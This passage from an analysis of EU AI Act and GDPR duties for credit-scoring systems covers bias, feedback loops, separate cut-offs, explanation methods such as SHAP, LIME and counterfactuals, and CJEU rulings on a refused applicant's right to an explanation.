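Article 10(2)(f) singles out feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape its future inputs. Suppose 70% of self-employed people in group B would repay a loan, but the training data contain few of them and the bank's credit-scoring model estimates 40%. With a cut-off of 50%, the bank refuses them all. It gets no new repayment records for them, so next year's model repeats the mistake.

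If the scorer had estimated 90% instead, the bank would have lent to them, seen 30% of them default, and had the data to correct the error in the next model. The loop therefore tends to correct mistakes that favour applicants but preserves those that hurt them.

In fraud detection, a feedback loop can make a group appear increasingly prone to fraud. Weerts and colleagues note that banks can investigate only some transactions, so the fraud they find depends on where they look. If groups A and B commit fraud equally often but investigators check group B twice as much, they will record about twice as much fraud there. A model trained on those records may then lead to even more investigations of group B.

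Reweighing cannot supply the missing repayment records of people the bank refused. Besides approving some applicants at random, the bank could use active learning, which here means approving the applicants whose repayment records would improve the model most.

Article 15(4) is stricter for systems that keep learning after release. Their providers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops. A scorer that the provider retrains once a year and releases as a new version arguably does not keep learning in this sense, but Article 10 would still apply to the data for each new version.

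### Whether separate cut-offs are legal

With separate cut-offs, the bank could refuse someone from group A who scored 0.4 and approve someone from group B with the same score. The decision would explicitly depend on a protected characteristic, which Weerts and colleagues classed as direct discrimination in their earlier paper. If the law protects that characteristic in lending, the applicant from group A has a strong case.

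The bank could defend the lower cut-off as positive action, a measure to make up for past disadvantage. EU directives let member states allow this, but national laws differ on whether private companies may do it. The EU's Court of Justice has also judged such measures strictly, mostly in cases about women's employment. In *Kalanke*, it rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men. It accepted a similar policy in *Marschall* because the employer considered each candidate's circumstances and could still choose the man. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a policy that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

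*The Neutrality Fallacy* concludes that a preference for one group would probably have to work as a tie-breaker, for example between candidates whose scores differ by at most 0.05, and allow exceptions. An automatic cut-off of 0.2 for one group and 0.5 for the other would be very unlikely to qualify. Switching to another method does not avoid the problem, because when repayment rates differ between groups, any method that equalises approval rates has to treat some people with the same risk differently.

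The best reply is that calling a correction "positive action" assumes the original decisions were neutral. If the bank recorded late payments more strictly for group B, a score of 0.4 in that group might represent the same real risk as 0.5 in group A. A correction would then remove a disadvantage without giving anyone a preference. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view when it told the dating app Breeze to correct its algorithm. The institute found that recommending dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others would not be preferential treatment.

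Weerts and colleagues also argue that a provider may be able to improve accuracy for a minority without disadvantaging anyone else. Giving the minority's records more weight in training might do this. But greater accuracy is not a complete defence. In *Test-Achats*, the Court rejected insurance premiums that used sex as a stand-in for factors such as life expectancy and driving behaviour. That ruling makes it risky to keep sensitive variables in models, although *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) argues for doing so because removing them can make outcomes less fair.

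The reply is convincing if the provider has evidence that the records are biased, but it does not justify equalising approval rates whenever they differ. A lower cut-off for group B looks like direct discrimination if that group really does repay less often. If the records are wrong, correcting them and keeping a single cut-off is legally safer and also targets the right people.

Data protection law also weighs against using a separate cut-off for each ethnic group. The bank would need to know every applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it used the system, but Article 4a requires that data to be deleted once the provider or bank has corrected the bias.

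### What counts as an appropriate measure

Meding argues that the measures Article 10 requires must go beyond technical fixes, and reads the article as a rule about input data. On that reading, correcting labels and reweighing fit the provision best, while changing a cut-off alters the output but not the data.

Technical standards may eventually narrow the options. An international specification, ISO/IEC (2024), describes techniques for treating bias throughout a system's life. The draft European standard, summarised in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, covers bias from design choices as well as data. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". Article 10 refers to harm and unlawful discrimination whether or not the provider objects to them, so a standard limited to bias the provider doesn't want could fall short.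 Internet Policy Review's *Standardised bias?* notes that it is difficult to get experts to agree on what bias is and how to mitigate it.

For the credit scorer's provider, the appropriate measure depends on the cause of the gap:

- If the bank recorded missed payments inconsistently, the provider should correct the records or choose a better measure of repayment. It can prevent a recurrence by giving the bank one definition to apply to everyone.
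- If the scorer is less accurate for some people in group B, the provider should collect more data on them or give their records more weight, then check that their scores are still accurate.
- If refusals have left gaps in the data, the provider needs new outcomes, which only the bank can supply by lending.
- If group B really repays less often, the provider should look for a model that narrows the gap at a reasonable cost. If it finds none, keeping the gap and recording the alternatives it tried may be the appropriate course.

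In each case, the provider should compare the result with the original model on unseen data and report how many good and bad payers in each group gained or lost a loan. It should also set a minimum group size for its measurements. In one evaluation of reoffending predictions, a test set of 1,235 people included one Native American and seven Asian defendants. Adjusting the cut-offs appeared to widen the racial gap for two of the three models, but it narrowed the gap for all three once groups that small were excluded.

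## How explanation methods work and how faithful they are

Article 13 also requires the provider of the credit scorer to make its output interpretable to the bank. The provider can build a model that people can read, or keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its score. The main worry about post-hoc explanations is faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output.

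### Models that people can read

The traditional readable model in lending is the scorecard, which adds or subtracts points for each fact about an applicant. Suppose a card starts everyone on 400 points, adds 120 for a monthly income above €3,000, and subtracts 200 for arrears in the past year. The bank approves anyone with at least 450. An applicant with a good income and recent arrears gets 320 points. Bank staff can see that the arrears caused the refusal, because the applicant would have had 520 points without them.

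The German credit bureau SCHUFA now has a score of this kind, which runs from 100 to 999 and is built from twelve criteria. According to PwC Legal, these replaced about 250 data points, and people with no payment disruptions get 264 points for that alone. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* reports that about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before switching.

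A readable score can still leave people dissatisfied. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints about the new score, including one from a person whose rating had dropped to "good" although, as far as they knew, their finances had not worsened. This person found the drop neither transparent nor justified. A scorecard shows how many points each criterion is worth, but understanding why requires the evidence behind the scorecard.

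Two other kinds of model are readable if they are small enough. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has arrears, and each path through the questions ends in a score. An additive model uses a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

f(x) = g₁(income) + g₂(arrears) + g₃(length of credit history) + …

The income curve might rise steeply up to €3,000 and then flatten, which a scorecard with one cut-off cannot represent. Microsoft Research developed a well-known version, the Explainable Boosting Machine. In all these models the explanation is the calculation itself, so it is necessarily faithful.

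### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many providers assume that a readable model must predict less well. Lenders usually measure predictive performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random good payer above a random bad one. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods on credit data, in which ensembles (combinations of many models) gained 3–5 AUC points.

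Comparisons with more flexible readable models have found smaller gaps. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, which means the opaque model would rank 17 more of every 1,000 pairs correctly. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that, on loans from the American online lender Lending Club, a readable model with a few inputs performed about as well as an opaque model with all of them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes Explainable Boosting Machines as comparable to leading opaque models. The readable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched XGBoost, one of those opaque models, on some data sets and fell slightly short on others.

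Opaque models have also improved. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 leaderboard of 41 methods on 142 data sets. The leader was a foundation model, which learns from many tables in advance and makes predictions on new ones. It beat its rivals 83% of the time, compared with 53% for LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and 25% for the best linear model. Scorecards are usually based on linear models, so this result counts against them. But the leaderboard includes no additive models, which are stronger competitors than linear models.

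*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods with one another on 216 data sets. Explainable Boosting Machines were among the best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone repays, no ranking of the methods held across data sets, and a data set's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best.

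The size of the gap therefore depends on the data, and the credit scorer's provider can measure it by training an additive model on the same loans. If the two models perform about equally, the provider has little reason to choose the opaque one. If the opaque model is clearly better, using the additive model would lead to more wrong refusals or more bad loans, so the provider has a reason to consider post-hoc methods.

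### Shapley attribution

The most widely used post-hoc method is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. It borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's average output given only the values of the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in that average from adding input i to S. The first bracket is a weight that makes the result an average over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

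Suppose a model estimates the probability of approval from income and arrears. For one applicant, the estimate is 0.60 when neither is known, 0.70 when only income is known, 0.40 when only arrears are known and 0.45 when both are known. The two inputs can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

| | Contribution of income | Contribution of arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10 | 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 |
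| Arrears first | 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Average | +0.075 | −0.225 |

The two shares add up to −0.15, which is exactly the difference between this applicant's 0.45 and the starting point of 0.60.

A trained model needs a value for every input, so the SHAP software replaces missing inputs with values from other people. To calculate v(income), it keeps the applicant's income, inserts the arrears of many people from a background data set, and averages the model's outputs. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, there are 524,288 sets to consider for each input, so general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate the shares from a sample of these sets. Faster versions exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees.

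### Local surrogates and counterfactual search

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The best-known method, LIME, works like this:

1. Create many artificial applicants by slightly changing the real applicant's details.
2. Get the opaque model's score for each of them.
3. Fit a linear model to those scores, giving more weight to the artificial applicants who most resemble the real one.
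4. Report the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. A coefficient of −0.2 for arrears means that, near this applicant, having arrears lowers the score by about 0.2.

A linear model may not match the opaque model closely, even near the case being explained. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's linear models typically accounted for 62% of the local variation in the scores when LIME grouped numerical inputs into bands, and less when it used the exact numbers.

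A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different in the input for the output to change. The software looks for the smallest change v that reverses the decision:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

Someone has to define the size of a change, for instance by deciding how many euros of savings count as much as one year of employment. They also have to list the inputs an applicant cannot change, such as age. Practical search methods are often approximate and may miss the smallest change.

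*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase the balance to $14,000. She might reasonably plan to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming that the suggestion will still work when she is two years older and that saving more than $14,000 cannot hurt. The bank's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation and guarantees neither, because it shows only that the model would approve a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000.

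### The choice of baseline

A Shapley share depends on which people the software compares the applicant with. In the example above, the starting point of 0.60 was the average for all applicants. Suppose the provider instead uses only approved applicants as background data, and the four probabilities become 0.85 with neither income nor arrears known, 0.80 with only income known, 0.48 with only arrears known and 0.45 with both known.

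| Background data | Starting point | Income | Arrears | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.60 | +0.075 | −0.225 | 0.45 |
| Approved applicants | 0.85 | −0.04 | −0.36 | 0.45 |

If a bank's applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than the average approved one, an explanation can correctly show income counting for or against them, depending on which average is used for comparison. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases. The explanation misleads only if the bank's staff do not know which comparison it uses.

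Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by testing a common shortcut that replaces the background data with a few typical profiles. With the shortcut, repeated runs agreed with each other but often differed from the full-data result. For one decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data set, the shortcut's top three inputs differed substantially from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% when the background was a random sample of real people.

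### Repeated runs

Because SHAP usually works from samples, it can give different explanations for the same decision. Hwang and colleagues ran it five times on each applicant with the same model, drawing a new background sample of 100 people each time. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the most important input differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32%.

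The results were much steadier on the smaller German Credit data, where the input that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs. Even there, the top three reasons for one applicant's refusal were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account and credit history in another.

The shares moved only slightly between runs, but several inputs had such similar shares that these small changes altered their ranking. Listing the top three reasons therefore exaggerates the instability. Giving the shares with a margin of error would show that the leading inputs are roughly tied. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting results from several runs, which a bank could easily do. One run over 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds per person.

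*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* checked 3,240 SHAP explanations and found that the shares added up correctly to about 16 decimal places. This does not show that the individual shares are stable, because SHAP guarantees correct sums either way.

LIME also depends on random samples. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found it less stable than SHAP on several business data sets, including German Credit, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* found the same on synthetic data. LIME can appear more stable than SHAP when the test rounds numerical inputs to the middle of a band. In one such comparison, a typical SHAP share changed by 0.0199 on a normalised scale and a typical LIME coefficient by 0.0072. But LIME's changes were often no larger than the variation between its own runs, so they are weak evidence that it is more robust.

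### Correlated inputs and retraining

When two inputs carry much the same information, a model can rely on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give income and the debt-to-income ratio as an example. If a lender trains the same kind of model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP may rank income as the top driver in about half the models and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68% of the 77 public data sets they examined.

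They also prove that with correlated inputs, no ranking can simultaneously match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Suppose two equally good models rank income and the debt ratio in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same for both models must contradict one of them, unless it ties the two inputs and so fails to order every input.

The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their attributions, which reduced reversals to below 1%. But the average may not describe the model that refused the applicant. A bank that wants the reasons for a particular refusal should prefer the attribution for the model it used, even if retraining would change that attribution. The average is more useful for general claims, such as that income matters most in the bank's lending.

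Correlation causes another problem inside a single model. SHAP combines one person's details with another's, so it may have the model score an applicant with a high income, small debts and a very high ratio of debt to income. No such person can exist, so the model was not trained on any and its score is arbitrary, but SHAP still includes that score in its average.

Retraining can also invalidate counterfactuals. A search for the smallest change tends to end just past the point where the decision flips, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this makes the best counterfactuals particularly fragile. An applicant who spends two years saving exactly the suggested amount could then face a new model that requires slightly more. Newer methods add a safety margin, but the applicant then has to make a larger change. *Robust to Which Model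 Change?* (2026) found that developers test these methods against different kinds of model change and that their published robustness scores are not comparable.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, on the same predictions. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data about reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit dataset, perhaps because it has 20 inputs rather than COMPAS's seven.

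They also interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had run into such disagreements at work. One had seen a bankruptcy contribute to a loan refusal in one explanation and count in the applicant's favour in another. The researchers then showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

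Part of the disagreement is harmless, since the methods measure different things. SHAP compares an applicant with other people, while LIME estimates the effect of small changes to the applicant's own details. SHAP can therefore give a well-above-average income a large positive share even though a small raise would make no difference. A provider should still choose the method based on what the bank's staff need to know, rather than on which method gives the most convenient answer.

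### What theorems rule out

A share of +0.075 for income does not reliably mean that earning more would raise the score further, though people often treat positive attributions as advice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP attributions cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output. The same is true of any other method with two properties: the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and in an additive model each input's share depends only on its own curve.

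The theorem describes the worst case among all the models consistent with an attribution, and it does not apply to simple models such as linear ones. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly. The bank can find out whether another €500 a month would help by entering the higher income and looking at the new score. This takes less computation than SHAP and gives an exact answer, though only for the change the bank tries.

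Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that, for some models, even exact Shapley values give more importance to an input that is irrelevant to the prediction than to one that is relevant.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a recipient can learn from an explanation. An applicant who knows only that the bank uses some kind of decision tree can rule out every tree that would have given them a different score. The explanation is informative if it also rules out some pattern of decisions about other people that the score left possible. They prove that SHAP is uninformative in this sense if the tree can have any number of levels, but informative if the number has a known limit.

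The negative result holds even for additive models made from unlimited trees, even though SHAP recovers each input's contribution to such a model exactly. Because a contribution curve can have unlimited jumps, its value at an income of €3,000 reveals nothing about its value at €3,001. Counterfactuals are also uninformative for unlimited trees, unless the search is guaranteed to find the nearest one. With that guarantee, the applicant knows that every smaller change would still have led to a refusal.

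Real credit models have limits that the provider knows, such as the depth of their decision trees. The theorems are therefore a stronger argument for disclosing those limits than for abandoning explanations. There is also practical support for explanations in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, which built new predictors from an opaque model's explanations and found that they lost little accuracy, so the explanations had captured most of what the model did. This result is an average, however, and the explanation given to a particular applicant can still be wrong.

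A provider can also produce misleading explanations deliberately, and Günther and colleagues point to research showing that outsiders find them hard to audit afterwards.

### Scoring the methods against the Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to rank explanation methods by how well they fit the law. They gave ten methods marks from 1 to 5 on seven properties, which fall into three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They then read the Act to decide which properties each provision requires. For each required category, they calculate:

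category score = Σ (legal weight × mark / 5) / Σ (legal weight)

The legal weight is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for an optional one and 0.5 for a partial one. The final score is the average of the category scores, or zero if the method gives the wrong kind of explanation, such as explaining single decisions when the law requires a description of the whole model.

For Article 86, the right to an explanation, SHAP is rated 5 on both faithfulness criteria, which gives a faithfulness score of 1. It is rated 4 on both stability and resistance to manipulation, for a robustness score of 0.8, and 3 on brevity, for a score of 0.6. The average of these three scores is 0.80.

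| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |
| Articles 13–14 (transparency and oversight) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 86 (explanation to the person affected) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP to extract if-then rules that describe a model's behaviour. Partial dependence plots show how the model's average output changes as one input varies, and Anchors finds a short rule under which the model nearly always makes the same decision.

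Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the ranking, but the ranking also depends on the marks, which are less well supported. ChatGPT proposed the first version of the marks, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reviewing the literature, without running the methods on data. They say the scores indicate promising methods but do not prove compliance.

Five of the ten methods got the lowest mark for stability: LIME, Anchors, two counterfactual methods and decision trees that imitate another model. Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory under all the provisions, yet Anchors comes second under Article 86 because its brevity offsets its low stability mark. Averaging the marks lets a method fail a mandatory requirement and still score well. Dividing them by 5 also inflates the scores, since a method that lacks a property altogether gets a mark of 1 and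 so still earns 0.2.

SHAP's stability score of 4 is hard to reconcile with the 42.9% of paired runs that ranked different inputs first. If SHAP had received a 1 as well, its score under Article 86 would have fallen to 0.67 and Anchors would have come first. The study also leaves out models that people can read directly, so it cannot show whether any of the ten methods is as good as a scorecard.

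### Whether a bank can interpret the output

The bank's staff don't need an explanation method to know what a score of 0.7 means and how reliable it is. If Article 13 also requires reasons, a scorecard or a small additive model supplies them under either the narrow or the purposive reading of the article. An opaque scorer with SHAP can probably satisfy the purposive reading too, but running SHAP alone is not enough. In its instructions, the provider should name the background data, give the spread of SHAP values over several runs and treat closely correlated inputs as a group. It should also tell staff to test the model directly before advising anyone on what to change.

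Günther and colleagues propose putting such information on an "explanation card" next to each explanation. In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on old German loan data, a refused applicant receives advice to open a savings account and deposit at least 100 marks. According to the card, this works only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, which the applicant could not tell from the advice alone.

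Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 already obliges providers to disclose unstable rankings, because the instructions must cover known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The argument is convincing if the bank uses the rankings to look for discrimination or to justify refusals, but less so if staff never act on them.

A single SHAP or LIME ranking without such information does not meet the purposive reading, because staff cannot tell whether a second run would give different reasons. It might still meet the narrow reading, because the article sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful.

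## What an affected person must be told

Article 13 helps the bank's staff interpret a score. A rejected applicant has to rely on Article 86 or on the GDPR's older right to information about automated decisions. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) have made the GDPR right much clearer.

### Who can ask for an explanation

The European Commission's amended text of Article 86(1) gives the right to an explanation to "any affected person subject to a decision". Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, takes this to include companies as well as individuals. This makes no difference for credit scoring, because Annex III covers only credit-scoring systems that assess individuals.

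The person must also consider the decision harmful, and Nizioł reads the word "consider" as leaving that judgement to them. On that reading, a bank could not reject a request for an explanation because it thought refusing the loan did the applicant no harm. The bank could still argue that the decision had no legal or similarly significant effect, but this would be hard to argue for a loan, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

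Article 86(2) allows EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, to restrict the right to an explanation or make exceptions to it. A member state might, for instance, restrict explanations that would reveal a criminal investigation. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) warns that companies may also avoid the right less visibly, by classifying a system as merely preparatory or procedural under Article 6(3), which removes both the high-risk label and the right.

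### The role of the system and the main elements of the decision

The explanation has two parts. The first is the role of the AI system in the procedure. A bank might automatically refuse everyone who scores below 0.5, or use the score to decide which applications a loan officer reads closely. An applicant who knows which happened knows whether to dispute the score or the officer's judgement.

The second part, "the main elements of the decision", is vaguer. Nizioł suggests borrowing from Polish administrative law, under which an official decision must contain its legal basis, the outcome, and the factual and legal reasons. A bank refusing a loan would then tell the applicant about the refusal, the lending rule it applied and the facts about the applicant that triggered the rule. Polish banking law already gives applicants a similar right to an explanation of a credit assessment.

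Article 86 does not list the information that must be given or set a deadline for giving it. In *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the Austrian social ministry, Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) note the lack of practical instructions. Their project held workshops with businesses and consumer groups and produced a manual for each side.

### What is left for Article 86 after other EU law

Article 86 applies "only to the extent" that other EU law leaves a gap. The main overlapping provision is Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. It applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing of personal data, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The person can then also demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, none of which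 Article 86 provides for.

AlgoSoc identifies two gaps that Article 86 can fill. Some automated decisions use no personal data, such as those based on anonymised location records. Many others are only partly automated, as when a public body uses an algorithm to choose whom officials investigate for fraud.

The gap for consumer loans is probably smaller. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess them, even if a person makes the final decision. Article 86 may therefore matter more to job applicants and people claiming benefits than to people refused a loan. But the words "only to the extent" in Article 86 imply that it still covers whatever the other laws leave out, which could include the system's exact role in the decision.

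### When a score is itself a decision

The GDPR right would be easy to avoid if a credit bureau could say that it only supplies scores and the bank decides. SCHUFA, the German bureau, made that argument in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

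The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument and interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. The bureau that produces a score is therefore making an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

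The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one. More seriously for bureaus, the ruling also brings such scores under the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions, which applies unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

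The bank in the credit example runs the scorer itself, so it is responsible for both the score and the refusal. It might have a loan officer sign every refusal and argue that a human made the decision. AlgoSoc reads the ruling as covering any automated step that plays a determining role, so the signature would not help if the officer nearly always follows the score. The bank could reply that the Court was addressing a gap in protection that arises when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. That seems a weak defence, since the applicant is no better protected when one company does both.

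### Why a formula is not enough

In the second case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating very good credit, although the assessment it had sent to the operator evidently indicated the opposite.

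An expert for the Vienna court said CK would need the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. To check this information, she would also need a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give this explanation even if the model is complex.

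The Court derived this standard from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. It suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not require this method, and left it to the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough for CK.

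The word "actually" matters for post-hoc methods because an attribution that changes from one run to the next is doubtful evidence of what a company actually applied. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself, but the Court did not adopt that test. It said she could check her personal data through the ordinary right of access, and it required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the two results differed. A person can therefore demand a true explanation but may not get the means to verify it.

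### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to disclose nothing more. The Court held that a company relying on secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The authority or court may require the company to disclose all, some or none of the secret material, but it cannot leave the person with no information. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case weighing.

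*CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, concludes that the judgment does not necessarily require a company to disclose a secret fully, since the company can explain its criteria or the effect of changing the data. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers within two weeks of the ruling to draw attention to it.

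Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the principle to SCHUFA in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data and cannot simply invoke secrecy. The court also criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. A court in Dresden must now rehear four cases, so how much detail SCHUFA must give is still unsettled. SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model involved, but Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated, arguing that they set a dangerous course.

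### Three answers to a refused applicant

Suppose the credit scorer gives an applicant 45 points out of 100, and the bank automatically refuses anyone below 50. The applicant has a decent income and one recorded missed payment. The bank could answer a request for an explanation with a feature attribution:

> We refused your application because you scored 45 points and we require 50. The average applicant scores 60. Compared with that average, your income added 7.5 points and your missed payment took off 22.5.

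It could use a counterfactual explanation instead:

> We refused your application. We would have approved it if your record had shown no missed payment in the past year and everything else had been the same.

Or it could give a plain account of the procedure:

> We refused your application. Our scoring system used the income you told us and your payment record at a credit bureau to estimate your chance of repaying. We refuse anyone whose estimated chance is below 50%, and yours was 45%. Nobody at the bank reviewed the result. You can ask a member of staff to do so.

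| | GDPR: which data, and how the bank used them | Article 86: role of the system | Article 86: main elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Mostly, if the figures are stable and the applicant understands the comparison | Only by implication | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Possibly, on the Court's suggestion, but it covers only one item of data | No | In part |
| Plain account | It identifies the data but not how much each counted | Yes | In part, because the reason for the low score is missing |

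None of the three clearly satisfies both rights. The plain account comes closest under Article 86, but it does not explain why the estimate was 45%. The bank could fix that by adding the counterfactual sentence, a statement that income counted in the applicant's favour, and the date, amount and source of the missed payment. The result would still fit on half a page and have a good chance of satisfying both rights.

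The attribution is the riskiest explanation for an applicant who plans to reapply. It gives income a positive share, so the applicant may conclude that earning more would not help, when another €600 a month might have been enough for approval.

### What the bank has to get from others

The bank can write the plain account without help because it knows what data it entered, what score came back, where it set the cut-off and what its staff did. For the other two letters, it needs the scorer's provider to supply software that calculates attributions and the background data this requires, or at least a way to change an input and score the applicant again.

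Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer alone. The provider's corresponding duty, in Article 13, is to cover explanation features in the instructions only "where applicable". A bank could therefore buy a lawful credit-scoring system and be unable to explain why it refused someone credit. The GDPR procedure for trade secrets offers little help, because the bank cannot give a court information that the provider never gave it. Banks would be wise to require the provider, in the purchase contract, to supply the information needed to explain decisions.

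Nizioł sees the same difficulty where a lender uses another company's assessment without knowing the method. The SCHUFA ruling solves it when the outside score largely determines the outcome, because the applicant can then ask the bureau for an explanation. But if the credit scorer uses a bureau's score as one of ten inputs, the bureau could say that its score did not determine the refusal, and the bank could say that it does not know how the bureau calculated the score. The applicant could then get an explanation of the score from neither, which would reopen the gap that the Court closed.

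### What an explanation can help people find

Suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The attribution and the counterfactual letter both mention a missed payment, so an applicant who has always paid on time would have reason to object. An applicant who received the plain account would have to request a copy of the credit record to discover the mistake.

The choice of counterfactual matters even more. The bank could truthfully write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €600 more a month. The applicant would then look for better-paid work and might never learn of the missed payment, the one fact worth contesting. A bank that uses counterfactuals should therefore also list the recorded facts that counted against the applicant.

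None of these letters would help applicants find other kinds of error. Most of the 760 good payers whom the scorer refuses may have accurate records but be better risks than other people with similar records. An accurate explanation gives them nothing to correct and doesn't show them that the prediction was wrong, though they could ask for a human review and offer new evidence, such as a job contract.

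Discrimination is equally hard to detect from a single case. A refused applicant from group B could receive a flawless explanation of the decision without learning that the bank approves group A more often.

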